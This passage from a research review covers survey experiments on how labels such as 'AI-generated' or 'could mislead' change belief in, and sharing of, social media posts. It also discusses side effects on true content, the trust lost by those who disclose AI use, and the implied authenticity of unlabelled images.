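| December | Altered | about −0.17 |
| December | Could mislead | about −0.21 |
| December | Could mislead + AI-generated | −0.34 (−0.44 to −0.24) |
| December | Could mislead + altered | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.18) |

Every label lowered belief. Again assuming a bell curve, the strongest label moved the average person from the 50th percentile of the control group to the 37th, while October's plain AI label moved them only to the 44th. Neither experiment included people who had never seen the false claim, so how much belief remained is unknown.

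The ranking of the labels is less certain than the table suggests. In October, "Manipulated" beat "AI-Generated" by 0.13 SD, a barely significant difference, and "False" beat it by 0.09 SD, which could be chance. In December, nearly the same AI wording had an effect about 0.09 SD larger than in October, on a new sample and a wider set of pictures. So changing the people and pictures mattered about as much as changing the label from "AI-Generated" to "False". The harm cue alone also did no better than the AI cue alone in December. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found the two kinds of wording about equally effective in Germany, although the text of their "Misleading" label also mentioned AI.

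Every image was misleading, so any drop in belief was an improvement. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that this design can't show how people respond to labels on harmless AI images. It also can't distinguish people who weighed the claim more carefully from people who rated anything with a label as less believable.

### Why two cues were not twice as good

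Wittenberg and colleagues designed the December experiment to test whether a label with both cues has a larger effect than the two cues' separate effects added together. It might, because "generated using AI" explains how the image could be false, and "could mislead people" gives viewers a reason to care.

The AI cue alone lowered belief by about 0.23 SD and the harm cue alone by about 0.21. The combined label lowered it by 0.34, which is 0.10 less than the 0.44 expected if the effects added up. The confidence interval for this shortfall runs from −0.04 to 0.25, so the effects may add up. If the cues did strengthen each other, the extra reduction was at most 0.04 SD by this interval.

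The overlap between the cues is clearer in ratings of the image's own credibility. The AI cue alone lowered these ratings by about 0.33 SD, and adding the harm cue increased the reduction only to 0.38 SD. The combined effect was 0.19 SD smaller than the sum of the cues' separate effects, with an interval that excludes zero.

The most likely reason is that many people already read "AI-generated" as a warning. In December, participants rated how much their label helped them understand whether the content was true or false. They rated the AI label 0.21 SD higher than the "could mislead" label, although only the second is about deception. "Generated using artificial intelligence" gives a concrete reason for suspicion, whereas "could mislead people" doesn't specify how an image might mislead. The October ratings complicate this explanation, because participants then found "AI-Generated" less helpful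 for judging truth than the other three labels. Another possible reason is that some people had little belief left to lose after reading one cue.

There is still a practical case for the combined label, because it reduced belief more than any other label in either experiment and participants found it much better than the plain "could mislead" label at explaining how the content was made. However, its advantage over the AI cue alone was about 0.11 SD, roughly the margin of error.

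### Doubting a post and sharing it anyway

Belief fell with every label, but the plain AI label barely changed what people said they would do with the post. In October it reduced their stated likelihood of sharing by 0.04 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.08. Its effects on intentions to like, comment and look for more information were just as close to zero. The other three labels lowered sharing intentions by about 0.19 SD on average. In December the AI label lowered sharing intentions by 0.07 SD, again not significantly.

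This matters because the plain AI label is the closest to what several large platforms use. But the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that the label has no effect. In December, the three labels with the harm cue lowered sharing by about 0.13 SD on average, only 0.06 SD more than the AI label did. An experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish a gap that small from chance, and many of the December effects on engagement were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The October result is better evidence that harm wording does more to discourage sharing.

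Wittenberg and colleagues explain that a label can affect belief and sharing differently because accuracy is only one reason people share posts. A post may also be funny or relevant to a friend. Someone might share the picture of Biden the Buddhist precisely because it is absurd, even if it is labeled as AI-generated. Participants answered the sharing question before the belief question, so forgetting the label can't explain the difference.

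If accuracy is one of several motives for sharing, we would expect labels to have a weak effect on sharing. For example, if a drop of one standard deviation in belief lowers willingness to share by 0.3 standard deviations, the AI label's effect on belief in October (0.14) would lower sharing by 0.04, and its effect in December (about 0.23) would lower it by 0.07. The researchers found these same effects on sharing. The 0.3 was chosen to fit their results, so the match proves nothing, but it is a plausible strength for the link, and the results can be explained without a special theory of AI labels.

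The effect of the October harm labels on sharing is harder to explain this way. They lowered belief by about 0.23 SD on average, which at the same rate would lower sharing by 0.07, far less than the 0.19 observed. Perhaps people also avoid sharing a post that a platform has marked "False" because doing so can make them look foolish or dishonest, which is usually not a risk with an AI picture. The experiments didn't test that explanation, and the unexplained part of the drop in sharing was smaller in December.

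Across all labels, participants were also slightly less interested in finding out more about a labelled post than an unlabelled one, by 0.11 SD in October and 0.08 in December. That is sensible if they have rightly concluded that the post is rubbish, but less welcome if the label has left them unsure.

### One post, in 2023

All of these effects come from seeing a single post once. The labels still had an effect after the distracting task, but that task added a delay of only minutes. The experiments couldn't show whether the effect lasts for weeks, or whether it shrinks by the time someone sees the hundredth label in a feed.

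The label was a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first. The averages therefore include both people who read the label and people who didn't. If only 60% had noticed it, for example, the 0.21 SD average effect in October would mean an effect of 0.35 SD among those who did. People would presumably be less likely to notice a label in a busy feed than in a survey about a single post.

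The date also matters, because in late 2023 many Americans had little experience of generative AI. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people who know the technology better may distinguish more sharply between labels. But someone who makes AI pictures every day may find "AI-generated" no more alarming than "taken with a phone".

### What people take "AI-generated" to mean

In a 2023 survey, Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand assigned each of more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China one of nine terms. Participants read descriptions of 20 kinds of content and decided whether their term applied to each. Eastwood, in *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, reports that people connected "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made using AI. They connected "deepfake" and "manipulated"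 with misleading content, whether or not AI was used to make it. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" changed which items people thought the term covered.

This fits the October result, in which "Manipulated" lowered belief more than "AI-Generated" did. Translating a label is also risky, because English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers took "artificial" to imply automation, but Chinese speakers associated the word with human involvement.

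Readers who understand that AI was involved may still not know how much it did. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants didn't treat "AI-generated" as a synonym for "False", but they rated headlines with that label as less accurate and were less willing to share them. To find out why, the researchers gave people definitions of the term in which AI played a smaller or larger part, as The Decoder describes in *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. The researchers concluded that readers assume AI wrote the whole article.

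The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines* reported that an AI label on headlines had about a third of the effect of a "False" label. For images, Wittenberg and colleagues' October figures put the proportion at about 60%. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison is loose, but a larger relative effect for images makes sense because AI origin undermines a picture as evidence more than it undermines a written claim.

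The assumption of full automation is also a problem for images, because AI edits can be trivial. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026) interviewed a creator who used AI to extend magazine images to fit a page layout. The creator hadn't disclosed this, partly for fear that viewers would think the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past. A label would have been accurate, but viewers who drew that conclusion would have misunderstood it.

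### Better design and more detail

A clearer design or a fuller explanation might help if a label's words are ambiguous. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs in August 2024, varying the tone, icon and colour, position and amount of detail. They randomly assigned 911 people to one design or to a control group without labels. Everyone judged the same eight images, four real and four AI-made or AI-edited. One fake showed Angela Merkel and Vladimir Putin dancing, and its real counterpart showed them shaking hands. In the label groups, every image had the label, including the real ones.

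The plainest design, with the words "Made with AI" at the bottom of the image, did most to convince people that AI had made or significantly altered it, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale. The same words above the image with a diamond icon averaged 3.46. Labels with the word "Deepfake" scored lower, and several participants complained that the term was unclear or didn't mention AI.

A panel based on Content Credentials, with details of how the image was made, scored highest for trust, at 3.44 out of five, against 3.00 for the least trusted design. But it was poor at conveying that AI was involved, so people can evidently trust a label without learning this from it. Participants complained that there was too much to read, and some couldn't tell which part of the image was AI.

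The exact ranking of the ten designs deserves little weight. Differences between them accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in people's judgements about AI, and the analysis treated each person's eight answers as independent, which exaggerates certainty. Gamage and colleagues also dropped people who failed a question about the label's content, so the results describe viewers who had noticed the label.

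None of this changed engagement. With or without labels, people's stated likelihood of liking a post averaged 1.6 to 1.7 out of five, and their likelihood of sharing it averaged around two. Scores that low leave little room for a label to reduce them. However, the literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies from that year in which engagement with AI-labelled content declined.

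Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, tested the effect of a label's level of detail. The basic label stated only that the image was AI-generated. The moderate label added a short description of the picture and the name of the AI model, and the maximum label also warned that the image might not represent real events. The 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates, each saw all three labels on different images, ranging from mountains and animals to protests and robot troops.

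Participants found the fullest label clearer, more informative and more trustworthy than the basic one. It made no detectable difference to how believable or manipulated the image seemed, or to whether people would like, share or comment on it. The content of the image mattered more, as people found the protests and troops less believable than the harmless scenes whatever the label. The study was too small to detect an effect like the 0.11 SD that the harm cue added in Wittenberg and colleagues' December experiment. It also had no unlabelled AI images, so it can't show whether any label worked better than none.

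Many of the students wanted to know which tool had made a picture, and about a quarter wanted to know whether AI had made all or only part of it. LeeYouk and Karahalios built a system that answers such questions. Creators disclose their source images, prompts and purposes and mark the regions that AI generated, and viewers can inspect the record or blur those regions. In a trial with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using posts about the conflict between the US and Iran, viewers consulted the disclosures and became more aware of partial edits. But approving of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. That may be the right response to a disclosure that only describes how a picture was made.

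A hedged label can also put viewers off more than a clear one. Software that detects AI images makes mistakes, so a platform that relies on it may be tempted to hedge. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested a hedged label in two Chinese experiments with 760 people. In the first, 371 participants watched short videos in a simulation of the video site Bilibili with no label, with "Content generated by AI", or with "Suspected AI, please verify". They then rated, on a seven-point scale, statements about wanting to avoid similar content. Average avoidance was 3.37 without a label, 3.67 with the clear one and 4.05 with the hedged one. Avoidance was significantly higher with the hedged label than with the clear label or no label, but the difference between the clear label and no label wasn't significant.

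Gong and colleagues attribute this avoidance to the discomfort of unresolved doubt. But their hedged label also included the words "please verify", which might put people off even if the label were certain about the AI. The videos in that experiment were openly about AI, including one on making realistic clips with the video generator Sora 2, so a "Suspected AI" label must have seemed odd on them. Avoiding a video is also different from disbelieving it, since viewers who scroll past a fake may already have taken in its claim. And if the label is mistaken, viewers who skip the video miss something true.

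## Survey experiments: labels on true content and the cost to those who disclose

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading posts, but many labelled posts on real platforms are true. For example, news sites illustrate accurate articles with AI-made stock images, and labelling those images does harm if readers stop believing the articles.

### Origin and truth

Viewers usually want to know whether a post's claim is true and, as Leibowicz argues, AI origin is a poor guide to that. The Haifa footage was AI-made and misleading. A genuine photograph of an old flood is just as misleading if someone posts it as a picture of last night's flood, and an AI-made picture of a wind farm can accompany an accurate report about wind farms. The table shows what an ideal labelling scheme would do in each case.

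| | AI-made image (labelled) | Human-made image (not labelled) |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | Belief in the claim stays the same | Belief stays the same |
| **False claim** | Belief falls | Belief stays the same, or falls if labels make people more careful |

No label about origin could do exactly this, because the true and false posts in the AI column carry identical labels. A careful viewer can only set the picture aside and judge the claim on the caption, the source and whatever they already know. That will lower belief in true claims that people accepted mainly because of the picture. So a modest fall in belief in true claims with AI images isn't necessarily a mistake, but it disadvantages whoever posted them.

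### All four cells at once

Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025) tested every cell of this table in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. In April 2025 they showed 24 social media posts, six of each kind, to 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the European Union, and asked whether they believed each post's claim. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-generated" on every AI image. Another group saw labels with deliberate errors, so that one in three AI images had no label and one in three human-made images had one.

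The control group correctly rejected 82.1% of the false claims with AI images, and the two groups that saw labels rejected 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Both side effects were clearly significant. Labels had no detectable effect on belief in true claims with human-made images.

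The sizes of the side effects are approximate because they come from the researchers' rounded averages. Belief in true claims overall fell from 43% to 41%. Since belief in those with human-made images hardly changed, belief in those with AI images must have fallen by about four points. Belief in false claims overall stayed at 28%, so a rise of about three points for those with human-made images must have offset the drop for those with AI images. The averages also imply that the control group believed about 38% of the false claims with human-made images, against 18% of those with AI images. Labels therefore reduced belief in the false claims that people mostly rejected anyway and increased belief in the ones that more often fooled them.

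Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the share of false posts that have AI images. Suppose people see 1,000 false posts, 200 of them with AI images (an invented share). A gain of 2.8 points on those 200 prevents about six false beliefs, while a loss of three points on the other 800 adds 24. Labels would prevent more false beliefs than they add only if more than about half of the false posts had AI images.

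The experiment may have exaggerated how much people rely on labels. The researchers asked people to identify posts with false claims and told the groups with labels that the platform flagged AI images, which invites people to treat the label as a clue. But the 84.9% includes the group with faulty labels, who did worse on false claims with AI images than the group with correct ones, so accurate labels probably help more than the combined figure suggests.

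The true posts with AI images were also slightly artificial. The team couldn't find enough real ones, so they rewrote the captions of misleading posts to make them accurate. Nobody in the experiment read a caption without its picture, so it is impossible to tell how much of the four-point fall came from viewers who reasonably stopped counting a synthetic picture as evidence, and how much was unwarranted doubt about the claim.

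Of the participants who had seen the labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms. But people with labels were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, by a barely significant 0.05 SD.

### Headlines, true and false

Altay and Gilardi had earlier found part of the same pattern in text. In the first of their two experiments, in late summer 2023, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Each headline had a human-written version and one that ChatGPT produced from the same article. An AI label lowered ratings of the AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, and the drop was similar for true and false headlines. The label also lowered ratings of human-written headlines, by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison group.

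Without labels, participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. A label that lowers both ratings equally doesn't change this gap, so it makes readers more doubtful but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The "False" label, which the researchers attached only to false headlines, lowered their ratings by 0.56 points and widened the gap.

People in the control group, who saw no labels, rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human-written ones. Labelling ChatGPT's headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, so a labelled AI headline was about as believable as the unlabelled human version of the same story. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote clearer headlines, and the label only removed that advantage. A publisher that disclosed its AI use would still be at a disadvantage to competitors that left their AI headlines unlabelled.

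Unlike the CISPA team, Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in how people rated unlabelled headlines. This may be because people have less reason to sort headlines into real and synthetic than photographs, or because the CISPA team told its participants to look for falsehoods.

In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, the "AI-generated" label significantly lowered ratings only when readers were given no definition of the term or were told it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The drop disappeared when readers were told that AI had only polished a journalist's text or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources.

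### How far the doubt spreads

People who doubt a labelled article might also turn against what it argues for, or worry more about misinformation in general. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested for both effects among 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, but this one drew its panel at random from postal addresses, so its results should be more representative of the whole population.

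Participants read an article, styled like the BBC News website, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy fell by 0.02 points, with a confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.07 calculated from the p-value, so a large effect on support is unlikely. Concern about online misinformation didn't change.

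This fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that a label doesn't weaken a policy argument. That finding is reassuring for governments that want to disclose their use of AI, but less so for anyone hoping that a label will protect readers from AI-written propaganda. Readers also saw the label only after reading the article, and the experiment covered only one policy, on which many people may have had settled views.

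Wang and colleagues expected the label to do more damage among people who had just read a short introduction to generative AI, but it did less. Based on their figures, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the introduction and about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. If so, labels could do less harm to true content as people get used to AI, but they could also cast less doubt on false content.

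### A label that made false posts more believable

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, a 2026 study from China published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label lowered belief in true science posts and raised belief in false ones.

In an online survey between March and May 2024, 433 people each read eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention, laid out like posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, drawing on articles from an official website that debunks scientific rumours. Four were accurate and four repeated the rumours. Posts were randomly assigned to carry a red notice at the top, "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI", and participants rated each post's credibility from one to five.

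The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points. The paper's regression coefficients appear to imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points, a change in the wrong direction and far larger than the other effects in this area.

Lin and Zhang suggest that the label makes false claims seem more factual because people think of machines as objective, but makes accurate explanations less credible because readers want them to come from a human expert. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. Their data partly support this. On food safety, the label raised the credibility of false posts less among people with more negative attitudes to AI. For false posts about disease prevention, attitudes made no significant difference.

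The choice of posts could also explain this result. Before the experiment, Lin and Zhang tested draft posts on 50 people and kept only true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so the true posts started near the top of the scale and the false ones near the bottom. Anything that made readers less certain would pull both sets of ratings towards the middle, and a red notice beginning "Attention" might well do that. A reader who had been confident that a rumour was false might move from one to two without being persuaded by it. Posts that started near the midpoint would give a better test, because their ratings could move either way.

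Eight posts is also a very small sample for generalising about true and false science posts. Lin and Zhang found no sign that the results depended on particular posts, but they concede that they had little power to detect this with so few. The fall for true posts agrees with the other studies, including an experiment with 11,044 people in which labels also lowered belief in true posts. The rise for false posts conflicts with both the CISPA study and Altay and Gilardi's, and it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

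| Content | Höltervennhoff and colleagues: posts with images | Altay and Gilardi: news headlines | Lin and Zhang: science posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made, true | Less belief | Less belief | Less belief |
| AI-made, false | Less belief | Less belief | More belief |
| Human-made, true | No detectable change | No detectable change | Not tested |
| Human-made, false | More belief | No detectable change | Not tested |

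The entries for human-made content refer to unlabelled items that people saw alongside labelled ones.

### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

The penalty falls on people as well as on content. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Trust fell in every one, according to the University of Arizona's account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

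In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found that the penalty on headlines vanished once readers knew that AI had played a small part. Those readers were judging whether a claim was accurate, and AI proofreading doesn't make a claim less accurate. Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging a person, and they may have held even a little help against someone they expected to do the work alone.

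Schilke and Reimann's follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, supports that reading. People who learned that somebody had used AI thought the person's way of working less normal, then the person less committed to the job, and then the work less authentically that person's own. Each judgement lowered trust, and none of them requires the work to be any worse.

These experiments mostly concern workplaces, and a student assessing a professor is in a different position from someone scrolling past a stranger's video. The cases closest to media labels are the firm with AI advertisements and the graphic designer, and disclosure hurt both at least as much as it hurt the professor.

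Trust in people also fell further when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann describe the resulting choice as being open and risking a backlash or staying silent and risking exposure.

### Political advertisements

Campaigns face the same choice, and they often have a legal duty to disclose. Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads carried the label that Michigan requires on deceptive AI ads, which describes the video as "manipulated by technical means". Others carried Florida's label, which mentions generative AI and doesn't use the word "manipulated". The rest had no label. About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use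 generative AI in political ads*.

Labels hurt the candidates who used AI, Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label, and they appeared only when people rated candidates from their own party or with no party. Brennen attributes this to people already rating the other side's candidates too low for a label to lower their ratings further. Campaigns advertise largely to raise money and get their own supporters to vote, so they care more about losing supporters' trust than other voters' trust.

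When attack ads had no label, viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding a label lowered the attacker's ratings and left the target's unchanged. Campaigns will see this as a reason not to label their ads. The label also didn't help the target, since it didn't undo any damage from the attack. Viewers seem to have concluded that the attacker had behaved badly without reconsidering their view of the target, much as viewers of the fake confession accepted that the video was a deepfake and still judged John Carter guilty.

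Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It tested two versions of a mock mayoral ad, one made without AI and one in which AI produced the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Viewers' approval dropped sharply when the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" appeared, even on the version made without AI. The consultants have an interest in showing that disclosure rules are harmful, and the word "manipulated" would make most people suspicious. Still, the result agrees with Brennen's, and with Altay and Gilardi's for human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated.

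The foundation also found that a larger disclaimer reduced trust, while many viewers missed a smaller one. Campaigns that must label their ads therefore have a good reason to make the label small. The shrinking notice in the Talarico ad fits that incentive, whether or not its makers had it in mind.

### Who gains by keeping quiet

A charity that illustrates an accurate appeal with an AI image would certainly lose some trust by disclosing it. If it stayed silent, it would lose trust only if somebody found out, but it would then lose more. Suppose disclosure lowered trust by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 30 (both figures are invented). Silence would lose less trust on average unless the chance of exposure was above two in three. If exposure lowered trust by 60 points, disclosure would be better once the chance passed one in three.

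Someone posting fake war footage has little reason to disclose, because a label would defeat the purpose of the post. Being exposed may do them little harm, since they can open another account. A penalty that merely discourages the charity gives them no reason to be honest.

Over time this affects how useful a label is as a signal. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI-made posts are harmless and 100 are deceptive, and that 60% of the harmless posters disclose but only 5% of the deceptive ones do. Then 5 of the 545 labelled posts are deceptive (about 1%), compared with 95 of the 455 unlabelled AI posts (about 21%). Viewers who trust a post less because it is labelled are therefore more suspicious of the more honest group.

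Campaigns seem not to disclose their use of AI. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. They examined 505 X posts with images that their software had identified as AI-made and found no disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them. Of thousands of campaign websites, one mentioned that it contained AI content.

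The lack of disclosures among the 505 flagged images is slightly weaker evidence against the campaigns than it seems. In testing, the researchers' detector wrongly flagged about one in ten ordinary images. It flagged only 6.1% of images on the campaigns' X accounts, so many of the 505 may have been ordinary pictures with nothing to disclose. Failing to disclose isn't necessarily illegal either, because most state rules cover only "materially deceptive" uses. But even if only 100 of the 505 were AI-made, finding no disclosures would suggest that the true disclosure rate was below about 3%.

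Self-published fiction shows much the same thing, with AI text rather than images. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that ran AI detection on 14,419 novels sold on Amazon. The books with substantial AI text, none of which disclosed the use of AI, sold in commercial quantities and took top positions from books without it.

A platform can encourage disclosure by penalizing creators who stay silent, as Meta is trying to do, though that deters only people who expect to be caught. It could also make disclosure less damaging to creators. Meta's "AI Info" label looks the same whether the poster declared the AI or software detected it, so creators get no credit for disclosing. Altay and Gilardi note that TikTok has used separate labels for the two cases. If viewers do judge people less harshly for disclosing AI use than for getting caught,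 separate labels would offset some of the trust that honest creators lose.

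## Survey experiments: what a missing label suggests

People who see AI labels on some posts may assume that the platform labels most AI images, which would make an unlabelled fake look more genuine than it would on a platform without labels. Psychologists first measured this kind of effect with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines.

### Warnings on some headlines but not others

After the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook began attaching the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to false stories. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested the tag on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Participants rated the accuracy of 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half invented. The control group saw no tags, and the other group saw the tag on six of the twelve false headlines.

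The tag lowered the perceived accuracy of tagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same group, untagged headlines gained 0.011 compared with the control group, about a third as much. The gain was about the same for true and false headlines, and the researchers called it the implied truth effect. Both changes are small, perhaps because many people overlooked Facebook's fairly subtle tag or didn't understand it. Of the participants asked about the untagged headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

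The second experiment, in February 2019, used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. The 1,568 participants all said they would share political content on social media, and they indicated whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

| Group | False, stamped | False, no stamp | True, no stamp | True, stamped |
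|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% | – |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" stamps cut sharing of the headlines that carried them almost in half, but they also made people more willing to share the four false headlines without a stamp. This happened even though the instructions explained that nobody had checked some of the unstamped headlines. At the end, 38.3% of the group still thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines.

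Adding the "TRUE" stamp removed the problem. Participants who saw it were slightly less willing than the control group to share unstamped false headlines, and only 16.0% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

An example shows why the second stamp helps. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and that fact-checkers check half of all headlines without making mistakes. If they stamp only the false ones, every true headline and half of the false ones stay unstamped, so an unstamped headline has a two in three chance of being true. If they also stamp the true headlines they check, half of each kind stay unstamped, and the chance returns to one in two. Pennycook and colleagues worked out a more general version, which allows for fact-checkers' errors, before they ran the experiments.

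The second stamp reduced willingness to share true headlines that had no stamp from 40.9% to 35.2%, which put accurate stories that nobody had checked at a disadvantage.

The anti-misinformation non-profit First Draft raised the same worry about AI labels in *There are lots of ways to label AI content*, asking whether they would produce an "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now usually call this the implied authenticity effect, in which unlabelled media seem more likely to be real when other media carry an AI label.

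### What a careful viewer should conclude

Some extra trust in unlabelled posts is reasonable. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 100 of them made with AI, and the platform labels 70 of those 100 and never labels a real photograph by mistake. Then 30 of the 930 unlabelled posts, or 3.2%, are AI-made. A viewer who would otherwise give every post a 10% chance of being AI-made should give an unlabelled one a 3.2% chance.

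The same reasoning works for any feed. If p is the share of posts that are AI-made and c is the coverage, meaning the share of AI-made posts that carry a label, then:

chance that an unlabelled post is AI-made = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The top of the fraction counts the AI posts that the platform missed, and the bottom adds the real posts.

| Share of posts made with AI (p) | Coverage (c) of 30% | Coverage (c) of 70% |
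|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 23.1% |

The middle row is plausible. *Drowning in AI Slop* cites a June 2025 audit in which the research group AI Forensics found AI content in roughly a quarter of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. The 30% column is probably closer to current practice than the 70% one, since platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified for the newer study.

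A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real when coverage is low, and very weak when AI images are also common. If 25% of images are AI-made and the platform labels 30% of those, nearly one in five unlabelled images is AI-made. A viewer who assumed that the platform labelled 90% of AI images would put the figure at about 3%. Most of the danger comes from overestimating coverage, because a viewer who knew the true coverage would lower their estimate only modestly from 25%.

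A well-informed viewer also doesn't become more trusting overall. If 10% of posts are AI-made and 30% of those are labeled, 30 posts in 1,000 carry a label and are certainly AI-made. The other 970 each have a 7.2% chance of being AI-made, so the average across all posts is still 10%. Labels only move suspicion from unlabeled posts to labeled ones, and for most posts that change is in the right direction.

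The first headline experiment roughly matches this pattern. The six tagged headlines lost a total of about 0.19 points of perceived accuracy (6 × 0.032), and the 18 untagged ones gained about 0.20 (18 × 0.011). The match may be a coincidence, because participants didn't know how many headlines the researchers had tagged, and they had their own opinions about the stories.

The arithmetic also limits how much a "verified" tag could help with AI images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing labels such as "Human-made". In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, a missing stamp was uninformative because the stamps covered 75% of both true and false headlines. But suppose a platform labelled 30% of its AI images and could certify only 1% of its real photographs. If 10% of posts were AI-made, certification would raise the chance that an unmarked post was AI-made only from 7.2% to 7.3%. A few "Human-made"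 labels might still remind viewers that unmarked posts are unchecked, a psychological benefit that the formula leaves out.

### Real and AI-made photographs together

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment, which found "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels about equally effective, mainly to look for the implied authenticity effect. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each, mostly about politics. Six contained AI-made or AI-altered images that had recently circulated online, including one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his fight with Jake Paul. The other six contained news photographs of real events.

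The control group saw no labels. Participants in the other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, picked at random for each person. Participants answered "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?", and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| Images in the groups that saw labels | Change in belief, compared with no labels |
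|---|---|
| AI images with the "AI-generated" label | −0.094 |
| AI images with the "Misleading" label | −0.096 |
| All unlabelled images | +0.018 |
| Unlabelled real photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (not significant) |

The labels had their intended effect on labelled images, at about 0.27 SD. The gain for unlabelled images was about a fifth of that size, at 0.057 SD, and was statistically significant both overall and for the real photographs alone.

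The result for unlabelled AI images matters most to anyone worried about deception, but it is the least certain. The increase of 0.011 could easily be due to chance. The difference between the real photographs and the AI images could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the AI images were unaffected. Pawelczyk and colleagues say they had too few participants to settle this.

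Without a label, the real photographs scored about 0.63 on average and the AI images about 0.27, so participants could already tell the two apart to some extent. A label lowered the typical AI image's score to about 0.18. The two most convincing fakes, the Tyson picture and one of Julian Assange, fell from nearly 0.4 to about 0.25. A picture of British police and imams started at only 0.11, so it had little room to fall.

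The participants were also unusually young, with an average age of 31 and only about 2% aged 55 or older. They rated their own internet skills at 4.3 out of five. Older participants tended to believe the images more. The results might differ among people who find it harder to judge a picture themselves and so rely more on whether it has a label.

### How many AI images a platform has to label

If labels lower belief in some AI images and raise it in others, low coverage could in principle leave people more deceived than they would be with no labels at all. Pawelczyk and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation. A share c of AI images carries a label and loses 0.094, while the remaining share, 1 − c, gains 0.018:

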